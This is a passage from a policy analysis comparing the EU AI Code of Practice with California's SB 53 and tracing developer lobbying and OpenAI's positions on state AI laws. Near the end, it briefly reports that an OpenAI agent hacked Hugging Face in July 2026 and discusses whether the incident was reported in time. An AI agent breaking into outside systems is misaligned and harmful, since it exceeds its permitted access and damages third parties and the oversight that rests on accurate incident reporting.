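California is stricter than the EU on whistleblower protection. Under SB 53, developers may not punish or silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Employees can sue. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

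The Code mentions whistleblowers only under the heading of a "healthy risk culture". It lists informing staff of the company's whistleblower policy each year and not retaliating as example indicators of such a culture, and signatories do not have to meet every indicator. The wording on retaliation is broad, protecting "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they obtained through work for the signatory.

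EU whistleblower law applies alongside the Code, but the Code's chairs considered existing protections too limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. So signing the Code is weak evidence that a company supports enforceable whistleblower rights like California's.

### Penalties

The Code contains no penalties, so a signatory that breaks a commitment risks a fine only if it has also breached the AI Act. In California, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

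California can seek up to $1 million for each of these violations, depending on its severity. The AI Act's maximum fine is about fifteen times as high, even for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold. The AI Office can also restrict or recall a model, a power SB 53 does not give California.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. So fear of private lawsuits, a common objection to state AI bills, cannot explain opposition to the safety duties in SB 53 as enacted, though it might explain opposition to other bills.

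### Training data and copyright

SB 53 does not cover copyright, so the Code's Copyright chapter needs a different comparison. The chapter rests on an EU rule about text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* explains that developers may generally scrape copyrighted web content for AI training if they have lawful access to it and the rights holder has not opted out. After an opt-out, they need permission.

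Opting out can be difficult. The European Commission's text commits signatories to obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's operator wants automated crawlers to leave alone. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable signals that are technically workable and widely adopted. The text does not specify which signals qualify, and SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* describes a later process to agree on them. A publisher that states its opt-out only in its website's terms and conditions may get little protection, because most crawlers do not process such terms.

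Signatories also promise not to bypass paywalls, to avoid sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent large-scale infringers, to take measures against infringing outputs and to handle complaints from rights holders. Their copyright policy must cover every general-purpose model they put on the EU market. The commitments on crawling make no exception for data collected outside Europe, so they can affect how an American developer collects data in the US.

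US copyright law has no comparable opt-out. A developer sued for copying works to train a model can argue fair use, which permits some uses without the owner's consent. Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for it. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the defence for training on books, in lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta. Neither ruling settled the matter. The judge in Meta's case stressed that the plaintiffs had failed to make the right arguments, and the judge in Anthropic's case held that fair use did not cover the company's library of pirated books.

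A developer can therefore honour opt-outs in the EU and argue for fair use in Washington without contradicting itself, because the two laws differ. But its factual claims in Washington can still conflict with its commitments in the EU. If it committed to respecting opt-outs for the models it sells in Europe, then told US officials that nobody could build a competitive model while respecting them, that would come close to an argument reversal.

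Disclosure of training data allows a closer comparison. AB 2013, a California law passed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CalMatters, developers must post documentation on their websites about the data they used to train any generative AI system that is available to Californians and was released or substantially modified on or after 1 January 2022. The documentation must include a high-level summary that covers, among other things, the datasets' sources and whether they contain copyrighted material. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

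The Code's Transparency chapter looks similar, but most of the information it requires stays private. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers use its documentation form to record the source, type and volume of their training data and how they curated it. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories give the relevant information to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model, but they need only consider making it public.

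AB 2013 corresponds to a requirement in the AI Act itself that developers publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office. This requirement applies whether or not a developer signs the Code, so a signature is little evidence of the developer's view of AB 2013. However, xAI's objections to data disclosure can be compared directly with the AI Act's requirement.

### Why a CAISI agreement is not equivalent

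CAISI tests models mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. The tests may be technically better than any that California could run because federal experts can draw on classified knowledge.

But CAISI is not a regulator. A developer may decline to sign a testing agreement or stop cooperating, and CAISI cannot fine it or block a release if the results are alarming. A testing agreement also does not require the developer to publish a framework, report incidents to the state or protect whistleblowers. At most, a CAISI test might count as one of the outside evaluations the Code requires, if the testers meet the Code's conditions on expertise and independence.

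Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it violates SB 53. This option covers only incident reporting, and neither the Code nor an ordinary testing agreement would qualify. A developer that supports CAISI testing has therefore accepted cooperation with the government, but may support or oppose binding rules.

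### Degree of match

| Requirement | EU | US | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and annually review a safety framework | Code | SB 53 | Full |
| Proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable | Code, by the signatory's own criteria | No general rule | None |
| Publish safety documents | Code: summaries, where necessary | SB 53: the framework, and summaries for each new model | Partial |
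| Give the regulator a full risk report on each model | Code | No equivalent; SB 53 requires summaries on internal use | None |
| Report serious incidents | Code: 2 to 15 days | SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Partial |
| Use outside evaluators | Code: required, with exceptions | SB 53: disclose whether and how | Partial |
| Protect whistleblowers | Code: example indicators; separate EU law | SB 53: enforceable rights for some staff | Partial |
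| Secure model weights | Code: a minimum standard | SB 53: describe and follow own practices | Partial |
| Pay penalties for violations | AI Act only | SB 53: up to $1 million each | None with the Code, partial with the Act |
| Publish information on training data | AI Act only | AB 2013 | None with the Code, partial with the Act |
| Respect copyright opt-outs | Code and EU copyright law | No equivalent; fair use is decided in court | None |
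| Give the government access to models for testing | AI Act: the AI Office can demand it | CAISI: by voluntary agreement | None |

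## What developers asked of the EU before and after the Code was published

Google and Microsoft signed the Code in the summer of 2025 after lobbying for months to soften it. Its thirteen drafters had published earlier versions in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Comparing those drafts and the final text with the companies' papers shows some of what the companies wanted and how much of it they got.

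### Access to the drafters

The fullest account of the lobbying is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the Brussels group Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their conclusions deserve some caution, but the report quotes confidential lobbying papers and draws on interviews with people who took part in the drafting.

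The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process and held separate workshops where model developers could talk directly to the experts chairing the working groups. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, almost half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other participants were largely limited to crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. One participant said that officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

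Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were heavily outnumbered, but they got more time with the chairs. There was a case for this, since developers know best which tests are feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require including civil society.

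The final months were less open. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that the Commission gave a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a senior Commission adviser until 2025, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no evidence for this claim. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that experts in the working groups also noticed a loss of transparency from around the third draft. Torchio and Goodger still judge that the Commission managed most of the process skilfully.

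Campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. But insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, which would have limited their influence over the text.

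### What changed between the drafts

The clearest link between a developer's request and a change to the draft Code concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories had to assess. Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated. They may instead have copied the same trade association's text, but each made the request in its own name.

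| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory systemic risk | Optional | Not one of the four named risks, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to get adequate information | Rules on lawful access and opt-outs cover only web crawling |
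| Copyright-infringing use and output | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Proportionate technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of service |

The final Code reversed part of the concession on discrimination by dropping the optional category of risks. After the third draft, eight current and former members of the European Parliament and other negotiators of the AI Act had written to the responsible commissioner in protest. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said they had never intended to make it voluntary to address risks to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change to the final text, but want a future version to name discrimination explicitly.

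A participant interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory said that the copyright provisions met the most resistance. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts reversed the burden of proof by making developers show that they had complied. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the second draft, asked that developers only have to make "reasonable efforts" on opt-outs and due diligence. The third draft used that phrase in its rule on datasets. A developer that buys a dataset now has fewer commitments under the Code than one that crawls the web itself. The final wording on infringing output, however, is stricter than the third draft's.

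Industry did not get everything it asked for. The same unsigned paper opposed compulsory third-party risk assessments, but the final Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions. Torchio and Goodger also list public transparency as a requirement that survived. However, the separate whistleblower protections in the third draft are missing from the final text, which has only the weaker indicators described earlier. Torchio and Goodger do not attribute that change to any company.

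Changes to the Code that followed a developer's request may have had another cause. The chairs also heard from governments, and the Commission wanted the largest developers to sign, so even a company that said little had some leverage. Google, at least, was happier with the final version, which its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* described as closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began".

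Meta was harsher, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Its chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign the Code without significant changes. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were invited to the workshops, which shows that they had access but not what they asked for. The investigation does not mention xAI.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and a Commission spokesman confirmed to Bloomberg that it had arrived. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the letter also went to several European governments and opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Other accounts describe stronger demands. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code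 of Practice*, the Mission called the Code "excessively burdensome" and wanted it withdrawn. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the Mission pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

In February, before the letter, Vice President JD Vance had warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could kill AI, and President Trump had threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American tech companies.

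The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May, about a week after the letter became public. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* describes several pressures, including heavy lobbying by the companies and criticism from other groups, so the delay is weak evidence that the letter worked. The Commission still published the Code. Bertuzzi reported that on 1 August, after most of the large American developers had signed, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to.

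In May an EU official said that the companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code, according to *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025). An official who wanted signatures had a reason to sound confident, but five of the seven developers did sign the whole text.

### Calls to delay the AI Act

The largest public call for a delay came from European companies. On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, more than forty chief executives and chairs asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models. They included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral AI, the French model developer. None of the seven American developers signed. Mistral signed the Code a few weeks later, so a company could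 evidently want the law delayed and still use the Code to comply with it.

In late June CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include the American companies Amazon, Google and Meta, similarly urged EU leaders to pause the AI Act. Under the rule set out earlier, this does not establish any one member's view. Meta itself called for a pause in October. In its October paper, Google asked for later dates for some duties, but not for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models.

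The Commission rejected the July letter the next day. There had been rumours in May that it was considering a pause, but according to Torchio and Goodger it had contemplated one only if the technical standards had problems. Companies need those standards mainly for the high-risk rules, which the EU later delayed.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It included the AI Omnibus and a part on data protection. Google and Meta had sent in their requests the month before.

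Google's submission, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), which appears under Google Germany's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for "not an overhaul, but targeted" changes to the AI Act. The most important change for general-purpose models was to raise the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and would most likely not be subject to the duties that the Safety and Security chapter covers. Google's largest models would probably still exceed the threshold, but some of its smaller ones might not.

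The Code's chairs had also urged the Commission to update the threshold, and SB 53 uses 10²⁶, so this request is less self-serving than it sounds. Google also suggested exploring a way to cover models that perform as well as larger ones with less computing power, which could bring in some models that the higher threshold would leave out.

Google's request on copyright, made three months after it signed the Code, concerned its commitments more directly. Google wanted EU copyright duties to apply only where EU copyright law governs the act in question, which would mostly exclude training in the US. The Code's commitments on web crawling contain no such exception, and the request would have narrowed the law they are meant to implement.

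Google proposed a single EU portal for incident reports under several laws, including the AI Act, and deadlines of around 72 hours after a company confirms an incident. That would be shorter than the Code's deadline of ten days after a death, but longer than its deadline of two days after serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

Meta's *Call for Evidence* (2025) went much further, asking the EU to pause the whole AI Act and then remove the rules on general-purpose models. Meta argued that harm comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses, and that other EU laws on data protection, consumer rights and product safety already cover many of them. But some of the risks in the Code, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control during development, can arise before anyone has put the model to a particular use.

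Meta also objected to the compute threshold. It said that estimates of training compute are unreliable, noting that the AI Office's guidelines allow an error of 30 percent. An error of that size matters only for models near the threshold. A model estimated at 3 × 10²⁵ operations would still be well above it if the true figure were 30 percent lower. Meta's stronger objection was that developers can match leading models with far less compute, and it cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence. If they can, the threshold would miss some of the models it is meant to cover. Meta wanted no test at all, but Google, which made much the same observation about compute, wanted a better one.

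In December, after seeing the Commission's proposal, Meta sent governments a list of amendments. Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), which Estonia's justice ministry registered on 18 December, asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, with fines suspended until August 2028. It no longer led with a call to abolish those rules, presumably because the Commission had left them in place. Meta did support one increase in the AI Office's power, putting it in charge of AI on very large online platforms, because it preferred one regulator to dozens of national ones.

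| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ operations | Google | Not in the Commission's proposal |
| Limit EU copyright duties to acts that EU copyright law governs | Google; Meta made a similar request | Not in the Commission's proposal |
| Remove or pause the rules on general-purpose models | Meta | Not adopted; duties and fines kept to schedule |
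| Delay the high-risk rules | Google, if guidance was late; Meta, until August 2028 | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Allow more time to label AI-generated content | Google, six months after the relevant code was final; Meta, until February 2028 | Delay to 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by systems already on the market |

The European Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month. The EU delayed the labelling rules by less than the Commission had proposed. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* gives the Commission's original date as February 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks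 the EU mainly gained time.

Campaigners saw the proposal as a victory for the companies. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) summarises research by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that seven of eight major proposed changes closely matched the tech industry's positions. That figure covers only changes the Commission proposed, so it leaves out requests the Commission ignored, such as Google's threshold and Meta's pause for general-purpose models.

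The companies may still get more of what they wanted on data protection. Google and Meta both wanted EU law to confirm that developers can have a "legitimate interest" in training AI on personal data, which would let them train without asking for consent. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states had agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that would open personal data to AI training. The position was not yet law and would leave the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

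At least two full signatories, Google and Microsoft, sought lighter rules in Brussels. Google did so both before and after signing the Code, and Microsoft did so during the drafting. A request from Google for lighter rules in Washington would therefore be consistent with its behaviour in Europe. Like the cost-minimising developer in the invented example, Google accepted the Code while still preferring a lighter law. There is too little evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and xAI asked for to say the same of them, and Microsoft's requests on the Omnibus are also unclear.

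### What signing has produced

Published safety frameworks are the most visible evidence of compliance, but signing the Code did not cause companies to start publishing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs by 2024. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta followed in February 2025, when xAI also released a draft. All four had promised at a summit in Seoul the previous year to publish frameworks. Meta has a framework but did not sign the Code, so having one is weak evidence that signing had an effect.

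Signing the Code may have changed what the frameworks contain or how closely companies follow them. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's account because the full documents are confidential.

Parts of the Code are also hard to check because their meaning is unsettled. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared in October, more than a year after the Code, to work out how to interpret the commitment and give companies a checklist. The Signatory Taskforce is supposed to help with such questions.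 The Commission has published its rules of procedure and list of members, but these do not show whether any member changed its practices as a result.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes from direct experience that the AI Office was cooperative in the first year, and that the formal requests of August 2026 were made on the assumption that companies had used that time to prepare their documents. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But it has limited capacity to check what companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

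The most serious public dispute over a signatory's conduct concerns an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. If Benifei is right, OpenAI either missed that deadline, published its post before it passed, or believed that the duty did not cover a model still in testing. OpenAI may also have told the AI Office in confidence without Benifei knowing.

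## OpenAI: from criticising EU-style state laws to citing the EU Code

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American state laws modelled on EU regulation gave China an advantage. Five months later it told the governor of California that a company that signed the EU Code should count as complying with the state's rules. OpenAI wanted relief from state law both times, but it first criticised EU-style regulation and then cited the EU Code as grounds for that relief. Whether the two positions contradict each other depends on which EU rules OpenAI had in mind in March.

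### The White House submission

On 13 March 2025, Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's fifteen-page submission on the AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). Much of it concerns export controls, energy and government purchasing. It also lists China's strategic advantages in AI, including an authoritarian state's ability to marshal resources quickly and two advantages that come from the laws of democratic countries.

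OpenAI criticised what it called "regulatory arbitrage", created by American states "seeking to pass their own industry-wide laws", some of them modelled on the EU's regulation of AI. It argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that complying could be burdensome enough to harm competitiveness and national security. It added that they might reduce the quality and quantity of training data available to American entrepreneurs. A state attorney general can indeed reach a company in San Francisco more easily than one in Hangzhou, but the same problem would arise under a federal safety law, so the point about enforcement is an argument against regulating American developers at all.

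The other advantage is copyright. OpenAI expected Chinese developers to use copyrighted works regardless of the law, so that countries restricting AI training would handicap only their own companies. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American ones lose fair use. It criticised the EU, saying that copyright holders' right to opt out makes access to data less predictable and hinders innovation, particularly for small newcomers. It wanted the US government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms.

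OpenAI proposed that developers work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" through a single office overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute. They would keep the government informed about risks and could test models on secure federal premises. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed the previous September, as an example of such a rule. It conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

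Under this plan, participating companies would have swapped binding state duties for voluntary federal ones. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI endorsed the principle that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't, but it did not say by whom.

The plan suited President Trump's new administration, but OpenAI had opposed state safety laws before he took office. Its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 cited warnings about the bill from Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress, most of them Democrats.

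### Signing the Code

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the Code, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company made signing conditional on formal approval of the current version by the AI Board, which represents the member states. This mild condition protected OpenAI against late changes to the text. By 1 August, the Commission had listed the company as a full signatory.

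Much of the statement concerns other things, such as data centres, ChatGPT in Estonian schools and funds for European start-ups. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," OpenAI wrote, and said it was time to "flip the script". It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses. It also suggested that the EU assess how its rules affect the supply of energy and training data. The point about training data was a milder version of the complaint about copyright that OpenAI had made in March, and the statement did not mention China.

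OpenAI presented the Code as close to its existing practice and said its own work had helped produce "a workable Code". It pointed to the system cards it releases with major models and to its Preparedness Framework, a document on managing severe risks first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025. If the Code was close to what OpenAI already did, the safety chapter added fairly little to its costs, and a company that cared only about costs would also have signed. OpenAI's account of the Code also makes it harder for the company to argue elsewhere that similar duties would be crippling.

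OpenAI later gave a warmer account of its decision to sign the EU Code. *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), which announced OpenAI's support for the separate EU code on AI-generated content, said the company had signed in 2025 because it believed that "clear, workable rules can help AI develop responsibly". That is compatible with what OpenAI said in July 2025, although it put more weight then on shifting attention away from regulation.

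### The letter to Governor Newsom

California was by then considering duties much like the ones OpenAI had accepted in Europe. On 9 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Scott Wiener expanded his narrower bill, SB 53, into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

OpenAI responded on 11 August with a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane never mentioned SB 53 by name, but he asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework such as the Code or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, both of which OpenAI had done.

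Lehane's main reason was that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He also argued that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and expertise in national security. He again raised China, which he said would benefit from "inconsistent standards" that burdened American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He asked California to exempt smaller developers and warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which many people blame for making housing hard to build.

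The next day OpenAI (2025) summarised the letter on its website. Lehane had put the Code first and the federal agreement second, but the post reversed the order. He had wanted California to align with standards adopted by "the leading democracies, including the US and EU", while in the corresponding passage of the post OpenAI mentioned only standards "being adopted by the US government". The request was the same in both, so the two texts do not contradict each other, but OpenAI gave Europe more prominence when writing to a Democratic governor than in a text that officials in Washington were likely to read.

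### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

It helps to separate what OpenAI demanded from how it argued for it.

| | To the White House, March 2025 | To Governor Newsom, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Relief from state rules on frontier models | Relief from state rules on frontier models |
| Offer in return | Voluntary cooperation with a federal office | A signature on the Code, or a voluntary federal agreement |
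| Role of EU rules | A model for burdensome state laws, and a source of copyright restrictions | A standard that California could rely on |
| Role of China | Gains when states regulate American companies | Gains when states regulate American companies inconsistently |

OpenAI's statements conflict most sharply on the effects of states borrowing from EU rules. In March, the company warned that state laws modelled on EU regulation could hinder American competitiveness. In August, without mentioning that warning, Lehane wrote that California could "promote innovation on a global scale" by integrating the Code's provisions and CAISI agreements into its compliance rules.

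One possible defence is that OpenAI's March criticism was about parts of the AI Act that the Code, which OpenAI later relied on, does not cover. Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. Colorado's 2024 law, the best-known state law to follow the Act, also regulates uses of AI, in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. "Industry-wide" describes a law of that kind better than one aimed at a handful of frontier developers. The Code covers only general-purpose models, and in March it was still a draft.

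Some of the submission's wording counts against this defence. OpenAI's worry about losing training data fits rules for building models better than rules for hiring software. The one state bill it named, SB 1047, dealt with the safety of frontier models, as the Code's longest chapter does. But OpenAI named the bill as an example of what it wanted Congress to preempt, and never described it as European. The defence is therefore plausible but unproven, and OpenAI did not offer it in the August letter or the web post.

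The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis for legislators, describes the bill as drawing inspiration from the AI Act, SB 1047 and the report of the governor's expert group. In March OpenAI had objected to state laws because they resembled Europe's, but by August it was treating the resemblance as a reason to let companies follow Europe's rules instead of the state's.

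OpenAI defended itself in its web post by saying it had "consistently argued" for uniform federal guidelines, citing its earlier submissions to Newsom and testimony to Congress by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its opposition to SB 1047 and its March submission support this claim. If OpenAI mainly wants to avoid fifty sets of state rules, it may not care much who writes the single set, and it would naturally suggest the European rules it already has to follow.

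However, the details of OpenAI's requests fit this defence poorly. The federal arrangement it proposed in March was optional, so different companies could have ended up under different rules. In August it would have accepted either the Code or a CAISI agreement, though the two have very little in common. Meta could have refused the Code and agreed to let CAISI test a model for national-security risks. California could not then have required it to publish a framework or report incidents, even though Meta would not have been following the same standard as companies that signed the Code.

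The cost-minimising developer from the earlier example would have written much the same letter. It would already have accepted the costs of complying with the Code, so it would gain from any arrangement that let the same compliance meet other requirements.

### The critics and OpenAI's best reply

In September 2025 an unsigned, annotated copy of the letter argued against it almost line by line. Its most important objection was that signing the Code is different from complying with it. If OpenAI broke its commitments and the EU chose to ignore this, California would have no way to find out and nothing to enforce. OpenAI could also sign the Code and then sell Californians a model that did not meet the Code's standards, while keeping that model off the European market.

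The annotator was equally critical of the CAISI option, because the agreement was voluntary and CAISI had, by the annotator's count, only about twelve technical staff. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to state ones but had not backed any binding federal law comparable to SB 53. The annotator also read the CEQA warning as an implied threat to leave California. That reading seems unfair, because Lehane was writing about rules that might drive out smaller developers.

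*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a similar critique by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. Two authorities harmonise their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but each keeps the power to enforce. Under substitution, compliance with one authority's rules counts as compliance with the other's, so the other loses its power to enforce its own. Lehane described his proposal as harmonisation but asked for substitution. The essay misquotes the letter in several places, but this argument holds for the actual wording, because a state that must "consider" a company compliant cannot pursue it for breaking state rules.

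The same essay disputes Lehane's concern for start-ups. SB 53's main duties already applied only to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, and in late August legislators raised that threshold to $500 million. They also dropped the audit requirement and later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Several trade associations also pressed for amendments, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's letter contributed.

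SB 53 contains a more modest version of OpenAI's idea, which lets companies follow an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting. The committee thought this might help lead to a national reporting standard. Legislators accepted that duplication can be a problem, but did not treat a company's signature on a voluntary document as enough to comply.

OpenAI's best reply would begin by pointing out that the Code has stricter requirements on risk reports, outside evaluation and security, and that the AI Act has higher fines. OpenAI generally sells the same models in both places, so Californians benefit from the precautions it takes for Europe. Filling out a second set of forms would take up its safety staff's time without making any model safer.

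This is a good argument for giving companies credit for what they do under the Code. It is weaker on publication and whistleblowers, where California requires more than the Code does, and it does not support the CAISI option. OpenAI's position would have been much easier to defend if it had asked California to accept proof of compliance with the Code only for the duties that both texts contain.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

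Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 differ. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* lists OpenAI and Meta among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. The committee's 11 September 2025 summary of positions lists several trade associations that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, but not OpenAI. Anthropic is the only frontier developer it lists as a supporter. A year later, OpenAI said it "has supported" SB 53.

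The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Before that, the company had asked for an exemption that would have left the bill with little effect on itself or on any other developer willing to sign the EU Code or work with CAISI. Whether that request counts as opposition depends partly on how the word is defined, but supporting a bill only after it becomes law is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, called OpenAI's claim of support "a little funny".

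The practices SB 53 required were probably not the reason OpenAI resisted the bill. Senator Scott Wiener said the bill codified voluntary commitments on testing and safety protocols that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already made, and OpenAI already published a framework and system cards. SB 53 mostly added legal force, including penalties for a company that ignored its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act is a frontier safety law similar to California's SB 53. According to MultiState (2025), it was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in October 2025 and could align the two states' rules. Hochul signed a version in December. The Next Web reports that since SB 53 became law, OpenAI has backed the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, both with stronger requirements than California's. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act when OpenAI began endorsing such laws, although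 Hochul could still have vetoed it.

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". If states adopt compatible rules, these become a national baseline that Congress can later write into law. Calvin said it looked like normal federalism. But the approach does make the common-standard defence stronger than it was in August 2025, because OpenAI now accepts binding state laws as the standard, provided the states converge.

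### Leading the Future

In August 2025, the month of the Newsom letter, a new super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The group's main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. The group campaigns against what it regards as excessive state regulation of AI. In November it named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

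nomadsvagabonds treats Brockman's money as part of OpenAI's lobbying strategy. But Brockman gave it in his own name, and a donation by an executive, like a letter from a trade association, does not establish the company's position. A company could back the RAISE Act while its president paid for attacks on the politician who wrote it.

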